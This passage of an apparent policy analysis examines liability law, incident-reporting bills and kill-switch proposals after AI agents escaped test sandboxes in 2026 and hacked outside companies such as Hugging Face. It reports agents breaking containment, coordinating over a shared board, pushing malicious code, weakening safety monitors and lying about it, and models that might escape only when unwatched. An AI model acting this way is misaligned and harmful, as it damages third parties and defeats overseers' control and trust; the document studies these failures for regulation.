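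The distinction between design and content has helped plaintiffs against social media companies. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a California jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a child. In June 2026 the judge let the verdict stand, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had hurt the plaintiff regardless of what anyone posted. Meta expects to win on appeal. Victims of a break-in by an AI agent would find it easier than Garcia did to separate design from content, because their complaint would be about what the agent did to their servers, not what it told them.

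State governments have sued OpenAI as well. Florida's case, filed in June, relies on product liability and failure to warn. On October 14 eight more attorneys general sued, each in their own state's courts, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk. These suits use consumer-protection law, as the title of *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) indicates. That may let the states avoid the argument over what counts as a product, but it would not help Hugging Face much, since nobody had sold it anything or misled it about ChatGPT. As of early December, the eight suits had not settled the question.

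Congress could settle by statute whether a model is a product. In September 2025 Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and give individuals and attorneys general a federal right to sue over defective design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so it might help victims whose only loss is the cost of cleaning up. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, and it has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Hawley's newer bill with Chris Murphy relies on reasonable safeguards instead.

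### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already decided that software is a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and covers software whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, liable without proof of fault. Free and open-source software is exempt unless somebody develops or supplies it commercially.

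The directive covers products marketed on or after December 9, 2026. The original text covered only those marketed after that date, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a correction added the day itself. The 1985 rules still govern older products. However, a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change comes from an update or from the system's own learning. An update that turned an old chatbot into an agent able to log in to websites might well qualify, if it created a hazard that the developer had not foreseen in its original risk assessment.

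The directive lets only natural persons claim, which excludes nearly all the known victims of 2026. A bystander has the same right to claim as a customer, but the directive covers only some losses.

| What a released agent does | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Shuts down a hospital system and injures a patient | Yes, for the patient |
| Deletes a family's only copy of its photos | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
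| Deletes photos the family can download again for free | Usually nothing |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the freelancer uses the data for work |
| Copies employees' payroll details | No, though data-protection law may help |
| Makes a software company spend a week rebuilding servers | No, because companies cannot claim |

The victim must then show that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must consider whether a product can keep learning after release, and under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An agent's developer would therefore struggle to defend itself by arguing that nobody had programmed the break-in.

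Courts must also consider cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. These requirements matter most when somebody hijacks an agent. If a criminal hides instructions on a web page and a customer's agent follows them and deletes a neighbour's files, the developer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the criminal. But a court may reduce the neighbour's compensation if the neighbour's carelessness contributed to the loss. A developer that still controls its software also usually can't escape liability by showing that an update introduced the defect after release.

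### Evidence and presumptions

A victim who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile documents that do not yet exist. If the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

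Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes a defect, or its causal link to the damage, excessively difficult to prove. The victim then has to show only that the defect or link is likely. Under the recitals, which give machine learning as an example of such complexity, victims are not expected to explain how an AI system works inside. The developer can rebut each of these presumptions, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden sees them as reversing the burden of proof in practice, which the directive's drafters apparently never intended.

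Under Germany's new law, third parties such as suppliers and service providers may also have to produce evidence, and an independent expert can examine source code or training data without showing it to the other side, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In a case about a released agent, a German court might therefore ask an evaluation partner what its pre-release tests found, although the partner could refuse to reveal trade secrets.

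The developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect using the best scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the developer's control. It isn't enough that the developer itself didn't know. After the disclosures of 2026, a developer would find it hard to argue that nobody knew agents might exceed their permissions, though the defence might still work for a new kind of failure. Countries can opt out of the defence, as Finland does, while Germany keeps it for most products.

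Victims have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable.

### The defence that the product was never marketed

Article 11 of the European Union's directive exempts a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This may not rule out every claim over tests, because "putting into service" means the first commercial use in the EU of a product that has not been on the market before, and the definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use.

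An older case supports a broad reading. In *Veedfald v. Århus Amtskommune* (2001), a Danish hospital ruined a donated kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid made in the laboratory of another hospital with the same owner. The owner argued that it wasn't liable under the 1985 directive because it had never put the fluid into circulation. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed, because staff had used the fluid to treat a patient. By analogy, a developer that uses an unreleased agent in its Paris office to serve paying customers has probably put it into service.

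An evaluation is a weaker case, because it serves no patient or customer, and a developer would say that testing a product comes before using it. It is also hard to describe an exercise on American machines as a first use in the EU. AISI ran its tests in Britain, and it is a public body, not a business. Member states may not make these rules stricter or looser except where the directive allows it, so France could not remove the defence for AI tests. It could still create liability on some other basis, such as fault.

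### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states were supposed to have ready by December 9. At least four have adopted them. Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in August, and Germany published its law in October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished in early November, but Reed Smith seems more reliable on Lithuania because it gives the act's number and adoption date. A few others may have finished since.

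Several countries will be late in writing the directive into national law. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not published a draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The delay matters because a person generally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone. Until a national law takes effect, courts can only interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the existing law's wording allows.

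Britain is outside the directive but may follow it. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October to treat software and AI as products. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have suited companies like Hugging Face better. It was meant to help victims sue under national rules on fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The proposal covered businesses as well as individuals, and any kind of damage that national law recognised, so it offered more than product liability to a company with a large clean-up bill. It offered less to an injured patient,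 because claimants would still have had to prove fault.

The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 amid concern about over-regulation, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in a debate on October 22, 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Stanciuc notes that parts of the Act are not yet in force, though the Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents.

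## The case for mandatory incident reporting and government orders

Liability of any kind helps only the victims who find out whose agent broke in. Supporters of mandatory reporting want the law to apply earlier, by requiring developers to tell a government about serious containment failures soon after discovering them. Under some proposals, the government could then order a developer to stop using the model.

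The events of July 2026 are good evidence for mandatory reporting. Anthropic found its own break-ins after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, while Google said nothing publicly until a newspaper asked. If OpenAI had also stayed silent, other developers might have gone on testing models on machines open to the internet. Krishnan reports that several lawmakers at the September 30 Senate hearing called for more public reporting of incidents and treated the attack as a warning against self-regulation.

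### What a reporting rule has to settle

A legislature first has to decide who must report incidents. The American rules mostly use a computing threshold, which covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Evaluation partners such as Irregular don't have to report, although they may be the first to see that something has gone wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute wouldn't have to either, because it tests models that others trained.

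The trigger, the event that makes a report compulsory, probably matters most. If the trigger is harm, a developer must report only after its agent has, for example, shut down a hospital's equipment. If it is unauthorised access, the developer must also report an agent that entered the hospital's network and left without causing harm. A still broader rule could require a report when a test shows that the agent can get in, before it has done so.

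Reporting deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but when the period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. It usually starts when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, so even a one-hour deadline would not have required a report before then.

Whoever receives the report must then decide who else sees it. California exempts its reports from public-records requests, and the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. Neither California's law nor the two federal bills discussed below would require the developer to tell the victim. In the haulier's case, an official in Washington could know about the stolen payroll file while the haulier did not. Notifying the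 victim as well would cost the developer very little and make a reporting rule far more useful to anyone who wants to sue.

### The rules compared

Two federal bills would create national reporting duties. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9477, in June. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, on July 23. They had split their Great American AI Act into separate bills, and the FRONTIER Act contains the safety rules for the largest models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

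| Rule | Status | Trigger closest to a break-in | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum fine | Hugging Face attack reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | Close to California's | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Probably not |
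| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Serious harm; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Arguable |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | In committee | Attempts to gain unauthorised access or evade oversight | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million a day | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | In committee | Loss of control, with or without harm | 72 hours | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | $1 million a day | Probably |

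Illinois also has a frontier-safety law, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as closely related.

Neither federal bill has moved far. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill has one sponsor and was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the same committee and the science committee on the day it was introduced.

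The daily fines could add up quickly. OpenAI had the Medicare breach on file by August 12 and emailed the Australians on September 10. Suppose it owed the Commerce Department a report and had sent one on the day of that email. Under H.R. 9477 the report would have been 22 days late, so the fine could have reached

22 × $2 million = $44 million.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would have been 26 days late, and the developer could have been fined up to $26 million. California's maximum fine is much smaller, at $1 million per violation, and applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but California's statute sets no fine if they don't.

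### Why California did not require a report

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the Hugging Face attack does not clearly fit any of them. One covers outsiders or models gaining access to a model's weights, and another covers loss of control over a model, but both apply only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. An analysis by the California State Assembly adds that a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage.

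The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit" it, so a developer that deliberately tests whether its model will lie does not have to report every lie.

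The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in its definition about deception, so KQED overstated it when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If an agent had escaped from the same test and injured someone, OpenAI would have had to report it. The exclusion may not have applied to OpenAI's test, since ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit software, not whether it will deceive its developer. OpenAI's better argument is that its agents escaped through technical flaws, which is not obviously deception.

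*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added the conditions about death and injury to the definitions covering model weights and loss of control. Without those conditions, OpenAI would probably have had to file a report with California. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator and has since won a seat in Congress, told KQED that he still considered it strong but did not think the work was finished.

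California has a way to revisit the wording. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. On November 18 the state also published broad recommendations for new AI safety legislation, including ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

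The cases OpenAI disclosed in October come closer to the fourth definition than the Hugging Face attack does. Agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied doing so. California would still have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could reply that the agents had merely read their instructions too broadly.

### The Hugging Face attack under the other rules

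New York's law would probably have produced the same result as California's, only with a shorter deadline for the incidents it does cover.

The article of the EU AI Act that contains its security duty also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to actual harm, such as serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The theft of personal data might qualify as such a breach. The code of practice gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model or the infrastructure it runs on. The agents had broken through OpenAI's own research systems before they reached Hugging Face, so a regulator could argue that the five-day deadline applied. OpenAI would answer that the research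 model behind most of the attack was never on the European market.

H.R. 9477 is much broader. A developer would have to report behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems. Behaviour during an evaluation is exempt only if the test was designed to elicit it and was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act once deployed. OpenAI would struggle to meet all of these conditions, because it had asked its agents to attack test software and they attacked another company. Developers would also have to report capabilities that could seriously assist cyberattacks on important software. OpenAI might therefore have had to report as soon as an evaluation revealed such capabilities, even if every agent had stayed in its sandbox.

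The FRONTIER Act copies most of California's list but requires a report of "loss of control" even if no one is killed or injured. The July text does not define the term. Agents that leave their sandbox and spend days on another company's servers are out of control in any ordinary sense. OpenAI could still argue that it was able to switch them off at any time and hadn't noticed what they were doing. That argument would be stronger for Anthropic's incidents, in which the models did not get past any barrier, and stronger still for agents with permission to use the internet. The bill could avoid this dispute by requiring a report whenever a model acts on systems its operator did not authorise it to use.

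A report about the attack itself would have come too late to help Hugging Face. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20 and announced it the next day, sooner than a 72-hour deadline would have required. But an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet in late May. If that sighting counted as loss of control or an attempt to obtain unauthorised access, the Commerce Department should have heard about it by early June, more than a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. An official who asked how the agents were coordinating might have prompted OpenAI to look harder at the message board, though the official might also have filed the report and done nothing.

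### The November revision and Cantwell's framework

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, but not its full text. The revised bill would extend developers' reporting duty to near misses and to incidents they should have known about. It would also let the government issue corrective orders and would leave stronger state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the bill contains new disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build other AI systems. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

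A rule that covers incidents a developer should have known about would solve much of the problem of incidents that nobody looks for. Anthropic could not have used its failure to notice the January break-in as an excuse if a reasonable review of its records would have found it. But somebody would have to decide how much searching is reasonable. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts, and a small developer could hardly do the same every week.

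H.R. 9477 already covers near misses, but only when the harm was reasonably likely, was serious enough to threaten national security or public safety, and was prevented only by luck or somebody else's actions. In the AISI evaluation, an open-source maintainer refused malicious code that an agent was urging them to accept. The developer's safeguards played no part in that refusal, so the case meets the last condition. Whether malware in one project threatens public safety depends on how many people use the software. A bounced email to the haulier would almost certainly fall outside the rule, even though it would reveal the same open connection as a delivered one.

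Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a broader framework on October 7. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, developers would have to report any loss of control of an agent, failure of an essential safeguard, or incident involving dangerous hacking abilities. They would also have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents. NIST would write standards for several dangers, including agents that escape from secure tests.

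The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* praised the reliance on NIST because companies can usually choose whether to follow its standards. A final bill might remove that choice, because Cantwell also wants independent auditors to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release a model, and a standard that a company must meet before release is not voluntary in practice. Cato criticised the framework for leaving open what happens to differing state laws.

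### Orders to stop a model

An incident report is more useful if the official who receives it can act on it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage match California's. A foreseeable and material risk is enough, so the Secretary could act before anyone is hurt.

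The secretary could first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip that step if the danger were too urgent. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. The provisional order would expire after at most 45 days. A 90-day final order could follow, renewable only on a fresh finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to 10 years in prison.

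Developers may dislike that courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. A mistaken order might therefore idle a company's best model for weeks. But the threshold is high enough that such orders should be rare. The sightings in May probably would not have met it, and it is debatable whether even the Hugging Face attack would have. A secretary could argue that hundreds of agents able to find unknown flaws might have done $1 billion of damage somewhere, while OpenAI would point out that the agents were looking for the answers to a test.

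Under the July text, therefore, a developer would have to report an agent that got out of its sandbox, but the government could order the developer to repair the sandbox only if it could show a risk of catastrophe. The corrective orders in the November revision seem meant to fill this large gap, and they may be more useful for containment than the power to shut a model down.

The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require companies to prepare for a government order. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026) describes its main provisions. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to halt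 a model, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a response in proportion to the threat, from slowing a model to switching it off. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million for defying a shutdown order.

OpenAI built a similar switch for its research models in November without a law requiring one. A switch works well for failures like those in 2026, when the model stayed on the developer's machines. It would not remove a malicious package that an agent had already published, or stop a copy of the model running on a stranger's server. The developer also has to know that something is wrong before using it. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for days before anyone at OpenAI connected them to the attack, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay.

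The Kill Switch Act would also require covered companies to report certain incidents to Homeland Security and keep forensic records, including the model's weights. Keeping the weights would help investigators, because a developer that deletes or retrains a model may destroy the best evidence of why it misbehaved.

Congress would need to reconcile the two bills before passing both. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce's emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such an order only if it expressly referred to the section of the Act that creates Commerce's power. Without that reference, a developer could ask a court to block a shutdown order from Homeland Security.

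### What aviation does with its near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The United States responded by creating a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe their mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, will generally not punish an accidental violation if the person reported it within 10 days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

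The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents and can demand documents and testimony. It determines the cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone, and courts cannot admit its reports in lawsuits for damages. The FAA handles punishment. NASA collects people's reports of their own mistakes, and they can be candid partly because NASA has no power over their licences.

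AI developers in 2026 were in much the same position as the two airlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had models that got online during Irregular's tests, and each had to discover the problem for itself. If someone had noticed the first case, a shared, confidential record of it might have prevented the others.

H.R. 9477 borrows some of this design. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer that filed it. Governments could not use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. A victim could still sue using evidence from elsewhere. These protections greatly reduce the legal risk of reporting honestly, but a regulator enforcing a containment duty would have to prove the same facts again without using the report.

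Aviation is an imperfect comparison because a pilot who reports a near miss could have died in it, and so has a strong personal reason to want the cause fixed. When an agent escapes from a test, the danger falls mostly on strangers. Developers may therefore need to face larger fines than airlines for failing to report incidents, and employees may need protection when they report what their managers won't. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no route to report violations. The bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, so this criticism is slightly too harsh, but nothing in the reporting provisions would stop a company from firing an employee who did.

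### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a board to investigate computer security incidents. President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security, with members from government and industry.

The board's best-known investigation concerned Chinese hackers who read the email of senior American officials in 2023 after obtaining a Microsoft signing key. In 2024 the board concluded that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had allowed the intrusion. Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers got the key. It later realised that it lacked evidence for the theory, but corrected its account only after the board asked about it repeatedly. A form with only the date and a short description of the incident would not have led to that correction.

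But the board had no power to compel testimony or documents, so it depended on companies' cooperation. It also had no statute behind it, and in January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members by memo while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. The National Transportation Safety Board has lasted since 1967 because Congress established it by law. It would be wise to establish an equivalent for AI by law too.

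The FRONTIER Act would require the new under secretary to review each developer's report, but its reporting provisions include no power to summon witnesses or demand further documents. H.R. 9477 allows subpoenas, but only to check whether a developer has complied with the reporting law. An official could use one to find out whether OpenAI had hidden an incident, but it would be harder to justify using one to find out why the sandbox failed. These limits are a serious objection to both bills because a developer's first account is often wrong. Anthropic, for example, withdrew much of its July explanation in September.

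Lau and colleagues report that the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran co-chairs, will draw on members' contacts in industry and government to assess the causes of incidents. This may help Congress understand an incident quickly, but it is a limited substitute for mandatory reporting because a caucus cannot compel anyone to answer its questions.

### Too many reports, and models that hide

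A low trigger could bury the regulator. Suppose one transcript in a million shows a model trying to get around a safeguard, which H.R. 9477 might well cover. A search as large as Anthropic's would then produce

481 million ÷ 1 million = 481 reports.

If an official needs two working days to assess each one, a single search at a single company would create about four years of work for one person. NASA manages roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year, but it has trained analysts to sort them. A sensible AI rule would require fast, separate reports when a model has reached somebody else's system and let developers summarise minor attempts every few months. California and the FRONTIER Act already use quarterly summaries for large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

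Vague wording adds to the volume of reports, because cautious lawyers will report anything that might qualify. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. The term "loss of control" could easily cause the same problem, so defining it in the statute would be safer than leaving the definition to a later regulation.

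A more worrying objection is that if every escape means a report and bad publicity, a developer has a reason to train its models until the escapes stop. This training might produce a model that no longer tries to escape. It might also produce one that tries only when it sees no sign of being watched, because developers can train only against behaviour they detect. Both models would generate fewer reports, but the second would be much more dangerous.

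The objection is plausible, but it applies to any pressure to reduce incidents, including lawsuits and embarrassment. Regulators can reduce the problem by punishing developers for failing to report, but never for the number of reports they file. They could also treat a sudden drop in reports as a reason to inspect. The exclusions for evaluations also help, because they let a developer test for concealment without creating a reportable incident each time. H.R. 9477 handles this better than California's law does, because the developer must still report a result that suggests the model would behave the same way in real use.

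### State laws, the new Congress and the president

The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in incident reporting, risk transparency and outside audits. It named no state laws, but Trahan's office said the provision was aimed at statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still have applied ordinary negligence law. It seems they could also have required developers to isolate and monitor tests, although sending state inspectors to check those tests might have violated the ban on new audit obligations.

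The ban on state reporting laws also covered more than the federal duty that would have replaced them. For example, states could not have required developers to report a "material failure of a safety mitigation", even though the federal duty would not have covered every such failure. Trahan's revision would preserve any state law that is more protective than the federal one.

Technology companies want a single national rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. For incident reporting, the cost of different state rules looks modest, because a developer could write one report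 to the strictest standard and send it to several offices. California also lets its emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of the state's own.

The White House has opposed both state rules and new federal ones. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026 his administration sent Utah's Senate majority leader a letter calling a Republican bill that would have required incident reports within 15 days "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

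Saxena reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Since then the Democrats have won both chambers, and any bill that does not pass by early January 2027 will have to start again in the new Congress. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act by mid-November, and Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

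Trump remains the main obstacle. Reuters took his September remarks as a sign that he would not sign new rules. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Reporting is probably the easiest of the proposals to pass, since it would burden developers little and some Republicans already sponsor it. But an override looks unlikely unless another incident does much more damage than those of 2026.

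States can require incident reporting without the president's signature. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and California is already considering new legislation. If California removed the words about death and bodily injury from its definition of loss of control, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to report many escapes to the state, whatever Congress did. The Justice Department might sue, but the companies would have to comply unless a court blocked the law.

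## Whether reasonable care can keep a capable model contained

If ordinary precautions stop nearly every escape, a legal duty of reasonable care will cover most of what can go wrong, and strict liability would mainly spare victims from having to prove fault. If capable models keep escaping from well-run tests, that duty will leave victims with losses that careful developers don't have to repay, which strengthens the case for strict liability or government limits on testing. Some evidence exists, but most of the numbers come from Anthropic's studies of its own models.

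### How often tests have gone wrong

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them Claude had entered outsiders' systems without permission, a rate of

6 ÷ 141,006 = 1 in 23,501.

Four of the six runs repeated the same exercise and hit the same company, so it may be fairer to count three failures, or one in about 47,000. The rate could also be too low, because Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have got online. If only a fraction of those runs had an open connection, the rate within that fraction would be much higher. The search also missed a set of runs that had internet access, including the one behind the January incident.

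The later search of about 481 million transcripts, which Anthropic described in September, included training environments and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

Seven bad runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but that figure shouldn't be applied to hacking tests, because most of the transcripts presumably came from work that gave a model no reason to attack anything. The search may also have missed some bad runs, because Claude was the reviewer, and Anthropic found in the same assessment that a model's written reasoning can persuade an AI monitor that the model's actions are harmless.

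Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. METR (2026) found no sign of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. A list of incidents doesn't show how often agents misbehave unless the total number of runs is also known.

### Why a low rate still matters

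Suppose a developer runs 100,000 hacking tests a year and fails at the rate Anthropic found in July. It should expect

100,000 ÷ 23,501 ≈ 4.3

break-ins a year. If the runs are independent, its chance of getting through the year without one is about 1.4%. Cutting the failure rate tenfold would bring the expected number down to 0.43, but if the developer also runs ten times as many tests, it is back to 4.3.

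Real failures are not independent, so the average rate is a poor guide to the worst case. By the count that METR's president gave the Senate, about 7% of the agents in OpenAI's evaluation joined the Hugging Face attack, roughly 1,600 times Anthropic's rate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands, which would make the percentage lower. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found the shared message board and passed on what they had learned. A weakness that one agent finds is then open to all of them. For a court applying Hand's formula, the size of the loss therefore depends partly on how many agents the developer ran at once.

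### Open connections and unknown flaws

The security executives who called the failures preventable seem right about the nine incidents in Irregular's tests. One of them, Robert Costello of Merlin Group, told Axios that frontier companies should set the standard for designing systems on the assumption that people will make mistakes.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, is much less confident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that she called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because a developer can harden its sandbox but will have much more capable agents in six months. If those agents are as strongly inclined to cheat as OpenAI's were, they will search just as hard for the next weakness in it.

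OpenAI's case supports Cotra, since the agents used flaws that nobody knew about. Even so, ordinary care might have made the attack less likely. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. It can be hard to tell whether a hacking exercise has a solution, but OpenAI knew that its models had never solved 198 of them. The agents also communicated through a shared internal service that was not designed to keep its users apart. An engineer could have learned this about the service without discovering a flaw.

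Care cannot prevent every simple failure either. OpenAI's September escape, for example, resulted from a misconfiguration. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reached GitHub through a leak in its sandbox. Both mistakes were probably avoidable, but a company that configures thousands of test machines will make some mistakes however hard it tries.

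Negligence law is fairly tough on a developer that fails to check a machine for open connections. A court asks whether a careful person would have checked that machine, even if no one could check every machine for ten years without missing one. In these cases, negligence already works a little like strict liability, provided the victim can prove the lapse.

### Whether a model's own judgement is a safeguard

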